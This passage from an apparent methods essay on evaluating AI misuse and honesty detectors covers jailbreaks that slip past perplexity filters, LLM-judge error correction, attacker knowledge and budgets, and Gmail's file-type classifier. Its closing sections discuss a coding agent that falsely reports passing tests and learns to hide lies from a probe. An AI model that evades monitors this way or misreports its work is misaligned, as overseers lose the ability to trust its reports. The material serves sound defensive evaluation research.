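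Their measure uses bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. They counted bigrams in about 1 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code, all from a public collection called Dolma. The probability that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair occurs. They add 1 to every pair's count so that a pair that never occurs gets a tiny probability instead of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

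$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt counts as a valid attack only if its perplexity stays below 38,276 as the window slides along it. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold because it accepts 99.9% of ordinary text, and it also accepted 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions. Sequences longer than pairs worked less well because many of them never occur even in a trillion tokens.

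The limit still lets an attacker include quite a lot of nonsense if it is spaced out. For example, if ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and pairs that never occur in the collection have a probability of 1 in 10 million, a window with three unseen pairs out of seven has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes. A fourth unseen pair raises the perplexity to about 72,000, and the window fails.

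Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The strongest was a random search that repeatedly alters a string attached to the request. Without the filter, its average success rate was 0.89. The filter stopped almost all of these prompts, so an evaluator who applied it only after the attack would have concluded that the attack no longer worked. But when the team changed the search to keep only alterations that passed the filter, the average was 0.82. Attacks designed to write fluent prompts did far worse. One that has a second language model rewrite the request averaged 0.13 with or without the filter.

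The averages combine very different results for different models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the adapted attack's success fell from 0.82 to 0.63, while on Llama 3.1 it barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. In a smaller test on 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues tightened the threshold to accept only 95% of ordinary text, and the attack's success on the same Llama 2 model reached only about 0.25. But a service using that threshold would reject one in twenty harmless texts.

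These results come from older models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the success rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems. Attack methods have also changed. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) finds its prompts with a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage at once. In one of its two attack frameworks, a random method gave prompts with perplexities three to six orders of magnitude higher than the diffusion model's. A perplexity limit that seriously hindered random search may exclude far fewer prompts when the attacker uses a diffusion model.

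### Why feasible text need not be fluent

Boreiko and colleagues also translated their requests into other languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German translations, 68.7% of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese ones. Its counts came from a collection that is officially English-only. This threat model treats most of the Finnish translations as prompts no attacker would send, even though they are ordinary requests for a Finnish speaker.

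*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for text written in ciphers and other encodings. Such text breaks into unusually short tokens because it was rare in the tokenizer's training data. Anyone can produce it with a free tool, even though it looks like gibberish. It is a useful attack only if the chatbot can decode it and still helps.

Harmless users also send unusual text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical documents, jargon and mixed languages can all raise perplexity, so its main test uses harmless prompts that match the attacks in perplexity. This matters for the cyber probe because a developer may well paste error logs and fragments of machine code into a chat.

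Fluent text can also be infeasible if it exceeds the service's length limit or if the attacker would need the probe's parameters to find the one paraphrase that works.

The test should include a perplexity limit if the service has a perplexity filter, and the evaluator should then use that filter at its actual threshold. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends such a filter for production use. If the service has no filter, the limit is an assumption that attackers prefer low-perplexity text, and including it will probably make the detector look better than it is. The limit may still be useful for comparing attacks with each other, which is what Boreiko and colleagues intended it for.

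### Compression, resizing and other changes in transit

Besides filtering files, services alter them before they reach the detector, so an attack that works on the original file may not work on the altered one.

Images are the clearest case, because social platforms routinely shrink and compress them. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attacked detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs. Their attacker wants a generated image to pass as real after the platform has processed it. He looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

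$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y_{\text{real}}\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ is the detector, and $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{T}$ that includes resizing, compression and the distortions of a screenshot. The loss $\ell$ is small when the detector classifies the image as real. By averaging the loss over many random transformations, the attacker finds a change that works under most of them, rather than one that fails once the image is compressed.

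The attacker could change only a strip at the top or bottom of the image, where people often put captions on memes. The strip covered 22% of the image's height, and no pixel could change by more than about 6% of its range. On unaltered images, one detector had an AUROC of about 0.996.

Budhkar and colleagues give two sets of figures for what appears to be the same setting, so it is uncertain how badly the attack damaged the detector. In one set, the detector took 78% of the altered fakes for real and had an accuracy of 88.5%. In the other, it took 35.6% for real and had an accuracy of 82%. The 35.6% figure is more credible because it matches its listed accuracy. Half the images were fakes, so a detector that missed 78% of them could be right at most 61% of the time. Even a 35.6% miss rate is a severe failure, as the detector had missed only 1% of the fakes before the attack.

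Budhkar and colleagues didn't ask people whether the altered images looked plausible, and faint noise in a strip doesn't look much like a caption. But someone who posts a fake can alter any part of it, so plausibility matters less here than access to the detector. Their attack used the detector's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score, so under the previous section's grades, it is conditional on the attacker having the detector or a good substitute.

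Services also transform text, so the evaluator should apply the service's own clean-up steps before checking whether the misbehavior survives. Suppose an attacker hides a request at the end of 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and the service keeps only the first 100,000. The cyber probe will correctly give the truncated text a low score, because it no longer contains the request.

### Counting only the valid cases

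Suppose an evaluator attacks the cyber probe with 1,000 altered prompts, all of which the service accepts, and the probe misses 300. Specialists read the answers and find that only 850 of the cases still contain the misbehavior, so the evasion rate may not be 30%.

| | Missed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior survives | 180 | 670 | 850 |
| Misbehavior gone | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

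Since only valid cases count, the evasion rate is 180 out of 850, or 21.2%.

A second figure, the yield per attempt, is the share of all 1,000 attempts that kept the misbehavior and got past the probe, in this case 18%. It measures how often the attacker succeeds, whereas the evasion rate measures how often the probe misses misbehavior that survives the attack. If an attack removes the misbehavior from 90% of attempts and the probe misses all the rest, the evasion rate is 100% but the yield is 10%. That yield is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but one whose account the service will suspend after five attempts may give up.

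### Errors by an automated judge

Reading 1,000 answers takes specialists a long time, so evaluators usually have an LLM judge decide which cases are valid. The judge makes mistakes, and they affect the two figures differently. Here is what happens to the example under some invented error rates:

| Judge's errors | Evasion rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| Rejects 10% of valid cases | 21.2% | 16.2% |
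| Accepts 20% of invalid cases | 23.2% | 20.4% |
| Both of the above | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Rejects 30% of valid misses and 5% of valid flagged cases | 16.5% | 12.6% |

If the judge rejects valid cases at the same rate whether or not the probe caught them, the yield falls but the evasion rate doesn't change, because its numerator and denominator shrink in proportion. Accepting invalid cases raises both figures here, because the probe missed most of them.

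The last row is the most worrying, because a disguise that hides a request from the probe may also hide it from the judge, particularly if both are built on similar language models. The judge then throws out the cases that the probe missed, and the probe looks more robust than it is.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the bias is easy to remove. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an estimate that epidemiologists have used since 1978. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of cases that the judge calls valid, $q_1$ the share of valid cases it recognizes, and $q_0$ the share of invalid cases it recognizes. The corrected share is

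$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the fourth row of the table, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$, and the judge accepts 186 of the 300 misses, so $\hat{p} = 0.62$. The formula gives $0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6$, or 180 valid cases. Applying it to the flagged cases recovers the other 670 valid cases. The evaluator has to correct the two groups separately because they contain different shares of valid cases.

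The evaluator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from human-labelled cases, which adds uncertainty. With 100 valid and 100 invalid labelled examples, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70% for the valid share of the misses. The interval widens quickly as the judge gets worse, because the denominator approaches zero.

Borrowing error rates from another test is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for one judge on biology questions and got 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of his comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, with a judge that is 80% accurate on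 each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They add that error rates can also vary by attack, since nonsensical strings may provoke rambling answers that a judge misclassifies as compliance.

The figures from Boreiko and colleagues show the same difficulty. Compared with their human labels, the judge they used marked 82% of real successes and 4% of failures as successes. If those rates held everywhere, the judge could never report a success rate above 82%. But the strongest attack scored 89% without the constraint, which the formula would correct to an impossible 109%. The judge's error rates on that attack's results must have been different from those on the labelled sample, which pooled all five attacks on four of the models.

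*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse performance for judges, including this one. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that they did little better than chance on the results of attacks. Voting among several judges didn't fix this, because they were sometimes unanimous and wrong. Yet the judge that Boreiko and colleagues used agreed with their human labels 92% of the time. Much of the gap is probably because the paper's labelers saw only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that are easy to get right. The paper therefore shows that judges are poor at the hard cases, but not how often they are wrong overall. For the same reason, its corrected success rates remove false successes but don't add back any real ones that the first judge missed.

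Hard cases matter most when the attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and the attack makes 100 attempts per request, there is a 63% chance that at least one failure will be counted as a success. In one of the audit's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many repeated attempts, and it ranked last after the correction.

For the cyber probe, the remedy that takes the least work is to have people read all 300 misses and use the judge only for the 700 flagged cases. The yield then doesn't depend on the judge. The evasion rate still depends on it, but only through the denominator, and specialists can label a random sample of the flagged cases to estimate how many are valid.

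## What the attacker knows and can spend

The written constraints for the cyber probe limit the attacker to 100 prompts per request, but they don't specify what he knows about the probe or what other resources he has. Knowledge and resources vary separately, though evaluators often cover both with one label, "white-box" or "black-box". A dismissed engineer might have a copy of the probe but only a laptop. A ransomware gang might have money for thousands of accounts and know only that the chatbot refuses some requests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats knowledge, constraints on the changes an attacker can make, and computational effort as three separate parts of an attack's capability.

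### Levels of knowledge

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of detectors for manipulated images, tests each detector against three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows how the developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third has the detector's parameters.

An attacker who doesn't know about the cyber probe writes prompts to overcome the chatbot's own tendency to refuse, and lowers the probe's score only by luck. The published jailbreaks that Kramár and colleagues tried are a fair model of this attacker. An attacker who has read a description of the probe can train a substitute on similar data, find prompts that beat the substitute, and hope that they also beat the real probe. Researchers call this a transfer attack. An attacker needs both the probe's parameters and the chatbot's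 weights to calculate the real score before sending a prompt.

The middle level covers very different attackers. In *SoK* (2024), Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide what an attacker may know into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defenses. They compared published attacks on image classifiers and found that information about the model had a disproportionate effect on success. But attackers who lacked it could do almost as well if they knew enough about the training data or procedure.

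Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, found transfer attacks much less reliable. When they had tried to attack commercial systems, they didn't know what data to train a substitute on. So they varied three things an attacker might get wrong: the source of the data, the model's architecture, and the balance between the two classes. Each can match the target's or not, which gives eight cases. They trained 72 image classifiers on tasks such as telling cats from dogs, using pictures from Bing for some and Google for others. They then tested attacks developed on one classifier against the rest.

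Architecture mattered most, and most of the optimized attacks almost stopped working when the attacker's model and the target had different architectures. Simple edits that need no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, beat the optimized attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed. One attack designed for transfer did much better, with a success rate close to 100% in four of the eight cases on the hardest task.

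The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Alecci and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for usually letting the attacker and defender share a dataset, and that assumption carries over to a survey of published attacks. All of this evidence comes from images, so it is a weak guide to how well prompts transfer between probes. Still, an evaluator who reports a transfer attack should say how the substitute differed from the target, since "black-box" could describe any of the eight cases.

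An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), elShehaby and Matrawy studied detectors that look for attacks in network traffic. Operators retrain some of these detectors regularly because normal traffic changes. The paper's experiments indicate that continuous retraining can make evasion attacks less effective, even when the new training data contains none. A thief's copy of the cyber probe may similarly lose value each time the company retrains the original, although he can still use the copy as a substitute for the current version.

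### Queries, feedback, computation and time

Researchers count queries more often than any other resource, but their counts don't match what real systems allow. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI how many queries an outsider could send to their system. They compared the answers with the number 11 published black-box attacks needed.

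| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Eight of the eleven papers fall in a range that fewer than 5% of practitioners reported. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, as it is for about 24% of the sample. The survey is a poor guide to chatbots because Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and because a public chat service has to accept queries from strangers.

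The value of a query depends on what the attacker learns from it. If a service showed users the probe's score to three decimal places, each query could give up to about 10 bits, enough to see whether a small rewording helped. A yes or no gives at most one bit. The cyber probe's attacker normally learns even less, because a refusal might come from the chatbot's own training rather than from the probe. If the probe only alerts reviewers, he may learn nothing until someone suspends his account. Intrusion detectors similarly alert the people who run the network. Outsiders can't see the results, so elShehaby and Matrawy consider attacks that depend on queries largely impractical.

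An attacker with a copy of the detector, or a good substitute, can replace queries with computation by testing a million candidates on his own machine and sending only the best one. A limit of 100 prompts barely affects him, so the evaluator needs a separate limit on computation.

Expert time is harder to count, and most researchers leave it out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that threat models should be based on cost. They reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

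Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a contest to evade phishing detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* explains that teams had to alter 10 phishing pages so that seven detectors would each rate them legitimate, while the pages still looked the same in a browser. A perfect entry took at least 70 queries, and the organizers had needed a few days of intense effort to get the maximum score. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of the field. A real phisher in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method, though the submission times don't show how many hours each team worked.

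An attacker also risks being blocked, which matters most to someone whose only account is in their own name. A gang that buys accounts in bulk can treat suspensions as an ordinary expense.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many of the strongest attacks use the detector's gradients (how each part of an input affects the score), and computing them exactly requires the detector's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized defending against sophisticated attacks.

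Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then got data from a security company whose phishing detector was in use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to decide. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

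They also describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which a learned model is only one part. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer learns little from it and has to get past every layer.

This is good evidence that simple tactics are common and often work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. The phishing pages came from a queue of uncertain cases. An attacker who had optimized a page against the detector would aim for a confidently wrong answer, which would keep the page out of that queue. The incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against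 Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for intrusion detection but cites earlier work for it, so it adds no independent evidence.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning. It says evaluators should assume the attacker knows everything about how a defense works, because they can't reasonably expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has no direct access to the model. This assumption also makes the results more useful. A detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but good results against an ignorant attacker don't show how the detector would fare against an informed one.

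*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows that a defense can look robust because the attacks used to test it are too weak. Some defenses for image classifiers had made the standard gradient attacks fail, but other attacks developed in the paper got past seven of the nine defenses examined, all of them accepted at a major conference that year. Limiting the attacker's computation can mislead evaluators in the same way. If a detector fails once the attacker spends ten times as much on computing, it protects only until someone is willing to pay that much or the price falls.

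### Where the two views conflict

Most of these claims are compatible. A phishing detector could fail against an attacker who computes gradients, even if no criminal has ever done so. What attackers have done is a separate question from what the detector can withstand. Likewise, the cyber probe could miss 80% of attacks by someone with its parameters and 5% of attacks by ordinary users.

Whether a company should pay for a more robust detector is another question again. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, answer it with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of its inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that a company would lose by switching to a robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does as well on attacks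 as on everything else. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the company breaks even when

$$z = A\,p$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one, but they acknowledge that attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the company can give up about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy rather than 0.95. For the cyber probe, the ratio could be much higher than ten, because a miss could contribute to a break-in while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes.

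The first of two conflicts is about how much credit to give a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues say that such defenses have value because these attackers are more common. Someone who follows Kerckhoffs would object that the protection disappears when the secret gets out. The best answer depends on what the secret is. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a defense that uses a secret key but allows the attacker to know its design and training data. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an operator can replace a leaked key but can't make a known design secret again.

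The second conflict is over whether past attacks predict future ones. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that a real attacker takes the easiest route to his goal. If so, past attacks were simple partly because simple attacks still work. If a detector stopped all of them, attackers who had never needed gradients might start using them. An evaluator can therefore use past incidents to decide which attacks a detector must at least withstand, but not to rule out stronger ones.

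### The file-type classifier in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers with different levels of knowledge against the system Gmail uses to check attachments for malware. Running the best malware detectors on every file would be too slow and expensive, so a classifier called Magika helps identify each file's type and route it to a specialized scanner. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it.

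The attacker starts with a finished piece of malware and alters it so that Magika misidentifies its type. Nasr and colleagues thought it more realistic to separate writing malware from evading the detector because the two require different expertise, though it might be easier to write the malware with the detector in mind from the start.

In their first threat model, the attacker has Magika's exact parameters. This assumption is usually generous to the attacker. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of practitioners reported giving outsiders enough access for such an attack. But Google had published Magika as open-source software, and Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could download them. Publication moved the attack from conditional to feasible on the realism scale used earlier.

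Across seven common file formats, the attacker could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes while keeping the file in its original format. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded. These figures measure how often Magika is fooled, not how often malware gets through Gmail. To test the full system, Nasr and colleagues sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, with permission from the Gmail team, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the file's extension first, because Gmail's other rules would have sent a file ending in ".pdf" to the right scanner anyway. A victim might be less likely to open a file without an extension, and some computers wouldn't be able to open it.

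In the second threat model, the company keeps the parameters of its live model secret, but the attacker knows the architecture and training method, has similar data, and can train substitutes. Retraining the model from a different random starting point helped, but not enough. An attacker with one substitute succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% for one who had the real parameters. As he trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, his success rate approached that of an attacker with full access. Changing which parts of the file the model reads also failed against an attacker with enough computation to train the substitutes he needed. He could replace some of that computation with queries, by sending test files to the live system to learn how it had changed.

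The defense that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against it, a highly resourced attacker who trained 512 substitute models, each with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

The 90% and 20% figures describe attackers with different knowledge. The first attacker has the parameters of the undefended model, while the second has neither the parameters nor the key of the defended one. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access could still beat the new system, as could one with a large enough query budget. The defense is valuable for Gmail because it takes away the attacker's knowledge and makes it hard to replace, but these results don't show that the classifier can withstand someone who has the key.

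### Why the Gmail study counts changed bytes

Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. An altered picture has to look right to a person, but nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment, so the changes only have to preserve its malicious behavior. Nasr and colleagues point out that changing 100 bytes isn't inherently more conspicuous than changing 10. Similarly, an attacker can rewrite any amount of the hidden comments in a web page's code without changing how the page looks.

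They count bytes anyway, for two main reasons. First, without any limit, the attack on the undefended model always succeeds, so the success rate alone can't show that the model is fragile enough to fail when only a handful of bytes change. Second, the count provides a common scale for comparing defenses. For example, training the model on altered files made it more robust against small changes, but attacks succeeded almost every time once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

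The number of bytes therefore measures the model's weakness, not a limit on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture real effort, since a motivated attacker could change more. They also found that changing many bytes at random can make even the defended model fail. The 512 substitutes are more relevant than the 50 bytes to whether criminals could get past Magika.

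### Setting budgets from evidence

An evaluator should base each part of the budget on evidence about the service and its attackers, starting with what the attackers could know. It is safest to assume that they know the detector's design, because staff change jobs and companies publish papers. They may not know the parameters or keys, but the evaluator should ask the operator for access logs showing who could have copied them. If the weights are public, as Magika's were, the test must include an attacker who has them. If only a few employees can access the weights, the evaluator can report a white-box result as conditional on someone stealing them.

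Rate limits determine how quickly one account can send queries, but not how many an attacker can send in total. To estimate the total, the evaluator also needs the price of a new account and logs showing how many flagged prompts an account typically sends before the service suspends it. The evaluator should check that the limits work in practice, for example by trying to exceed them on a private copy of the service.

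Incident records show the minimum effort to expect from attackers, but not the maximum. In the case Google reported, an attacker kept using the same pretext for weeks, so a ten-minute budget would be too small for the cyber probe.

A rational attacker won't spend more on evading the detector than success is worth to him, or more than the same result would cost by other means, which sets a rough maximum on his budget. Suppose a gang expects to earn $10,000 from a break-in but could hire an equally helpful expert for $2,000. It has no reason to spend more than $2,000 on getting past the cyber probe.

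To turn this into a number of prompts, suppose that a new account costs $20 and lasts for 40 flagged prompts, so that each flagged prompt uses up $0.50 of an account. If writing each prompt takes another $0.50 of someone's time, the gang can afford 2,000 flagged prompts, spread over 50 accounts. If it automates the writing at almost no cost, it can afford about 4,000. The same $2,000 buys different things for attackers with different knowledge:

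| Attacker | Knowledge of the probe | Prompts to the live service | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who tries a pretext found online | None | 20, from one account | An hour of his time |
| Gang | Design only | 2,000, from 50 accounts | None left |
| Gang with stolen copies of the chatbot and probe | Parameters | 20, from one account | Almost $2,000 of computing and expert time |

All these numbers are invented, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some attackers don't care about profit, and an intelligence service may value one target far more than any gang would. The evaluator should therefore continue the attack well past the estimated budget and record the evasion rate at several points, for example at 200, 2,000 and 20,000 prompts. Someone who thinks the gang would spend ten times as much can then use the rate at 20,000.

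Budgets need a date, as realism grades do, because an old budget may be too small once the operator raises a rate limit, someone releases a tool that automates the work, or the company publishes its model weights.

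## When the monitored model is the adversary

The test-claim probe's adversary is the coding agent itself, which both writes the false report and produces the activations that the probe scores. There is no outside attacker with an attack budget, and the agent may have no goal that concerns the probe. An evaluator still has to work out what information the adversary has about the detector and what it can change, but the answers depend on how the developer trains, chooses and deploys the agent.

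Four kinds of pressure can make the probe miss more false claims:

- *Distribution shift.* The agent's tasks or writing change for reasons unrelated to the probe.
- *Training.* The agent earns more reward when the probe's score is low.
- *Selection.* The developer trains several agents and prefers one that the probe rarely flags.
- *Deliberate reasoning.* The agent takes its monitor into account when it decides what to write.

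The realism grades apply to all of these, but the evidence for a grade comes mostly from the developer's own records. For the test-claim probe, it might look like this:

| Pressure | Documented | Feasible | Conditional | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Logs show comparable agents doing such tasks | The service accepts the tasks, and the agent makes false claims in a trial | The shift depends on a possible change, such as a new model | The service would never receive such tasks |
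| Training | Records show that a developer trained a comparable agent on a probe's score | The developer has approved such training, and a small trial gives a working agent | The developer would have to start using the score | The reward pays for evasion itself, which no developer wants |
| Selection | Release records show that flag rates affected the choice | The developer sees flag rates for several candidates, and a trial shows they could change the choice | The developer would have to start comparing flag rates | The test picks from 1,000 candidates, but the developer trains five |
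| Deliberate reasoning | Logs from ordinary use show a comparable agent discussing its monitor and changing its report | The agent does this in a trial with its normal instructions | The agent does this only when the evaluator supplies the motive | The agent sees its live probe score, which no deployed agent does |

### When the agent's work changes

Ordinary distribution shift can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy even though the agent receives no information about the probe. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained linear probes on DolusChat, about 65,000 examples, written by other models, in which an assistant either tells the truth about facts in its instructions or lies about them. When the researchers applied such a probe to answers from the 8-billion-parameter model they were training, it flagged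 more than half of the truthful ones at the settings that caught the most lies. They had set the threshold to catch a given share of lies, so the shift caused false alarms. With a threshold fixed in advance, a shift can cause missed lies instead.

Each agent update will expose the test-claim probe to a shift like this, because the new version writes differently and has different activations. An evaluator should measure this effect first. Suppose the probe misses 10% of the old agent's false reports, 30% of the new agent's, and 38% after the developer trains the new agent on the probe's score. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole 28-point rise to that training. To measure the effect of training on the score, the evaluator should train a second copy of the new agent on the same tasks without the score and compare the probe's miss rates on the two copies.

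### When training rewards a low score

The developer might lower the agent's reward whenever the probe flags a report. The agent never sees the probe's score, but each reward carries a little information about the probe, and training shifts the agent towards reports that earned more. Honest reports avoid the penalty, but so do false reports that the probe misses, so training can favor either unless another part of the reward distinguishes them.

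Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a less direct arrangement, in which a probe chose which answers received a costly check that detected lies. A cheap simulated labeler that usually preferred lies judged the rest, and the model learned from the resulting preferences. Some models became honest, while others kept lying in ways the probe missed. The outcome depended on the probe's accuracy, how much the training method let the model explore its own answers, and how strongly it penalized the model for drifting from its starting point.

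The phrase "trained against the probe" describes many different threat models. An evaluator who wants a realistic test has to copy the developer's reward, training method and penalties, since a weaker penalty could produce a model that evades the probe where the developer's would have produced an honest one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters and found fewer undetected lies in larger models. When the probe used for labeling caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest model and 14% from the largest. This is encouraging, but every comparison in their training data paired a truthful answer with a lie, which is not the case in real preference data. They also acknowledge that developers now rely less on preferences and more on rewards that a program can verify. A coding agent's reward may well depend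 on whether the tests pass, which gives it a different reason to misreport the results.

In both papers, the probe scored the original model's activations even after training had changed the model, so the trained model could lower its score only by writing different text. The deployed test-claim probe reads the running agent's activations, so training could also lower the score by changing how the agent represents a false claim internally. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the trained model's activations and found about the same rate of undetected lies. But the probe had not scored those activations during training, so if a developer trains on scores from the running agent's activations, the evaluator needs to test that arrangement separately.

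An agent trained on the probe's score is a realistic adversary if the developer trains its own agents that way. Otherwise, the test shows only what could happen if the developer started to. It could do so unintentionally. For example, if engineers remove every flagged transcript from the next agent's training data, the only false reports left are the ones the probe missed, and the next agent learns to imitate them. An evaluator should therefore check how the developer uses the probe's flags before accepting its statement that it doesn't train on the probe.

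If the developer doesn't use the probe's scores in training and doesn't plan to, training against the probe is a stress test. It may show how much the probe depends on superficial features of a false report, but the evasion rate doesn't apply to the agent that users will get.

### When developers choose among models

Developers usually train several versions of a model and release one. Suppose the test-claim probe scores three candidates:

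| Candidate | Reports with false claims | Share of those the probe catches | Reports correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 75% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |

A developer who wants the fewest flags picks C, which is also the most honest. But if C is too slow, leaving A and B, the developer picks B, which makes more false claims than A and hides them better. Selecting for the fewest flags helps when the candidates differ mainly in honesty, but does harm when they differ mainly in how visible their false claims are.

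Selecting one of 20 candidates conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information about the probe, far less than thousands of rewards can. But the effect can accumulate if the developer trains each new agent from the previously selected one.

To test how selection affects the probe, an evaluator can use the developer's rule to pick a winner from the real candidates, then re-run the tests behind every candidate's reports to find false claims. If the probe misses a larger share of the winner's false claims than of the other candidates', selection has probably made the probe less reliable. The evaluator should make this comparison on new tasks, because the winner may have been picked partly through luck on the old ones.

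There is less evidence about selection than about training. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it used a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use of the model. A blocking evaluation is a form of selection, since a model that fails can't proceed to internal use. OpenAI doesn't mention whether any detector's score counts towards passing, so this is a reason to think selection on a probe's score could happen, but it doesn't show that it has.

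### When the model reasons about its monitor

An agent could learn about the test-claim probe from research papers in its training data, from its instructions, from a file in the project it is editing, or from a message saying that someone flagged its last report. From most of these, it would learn that a probe exists and roughly what the probe looks for, but not the probe's parameters. In ordinary use, the agent also can't see the probe's score or directly edit its own activations.

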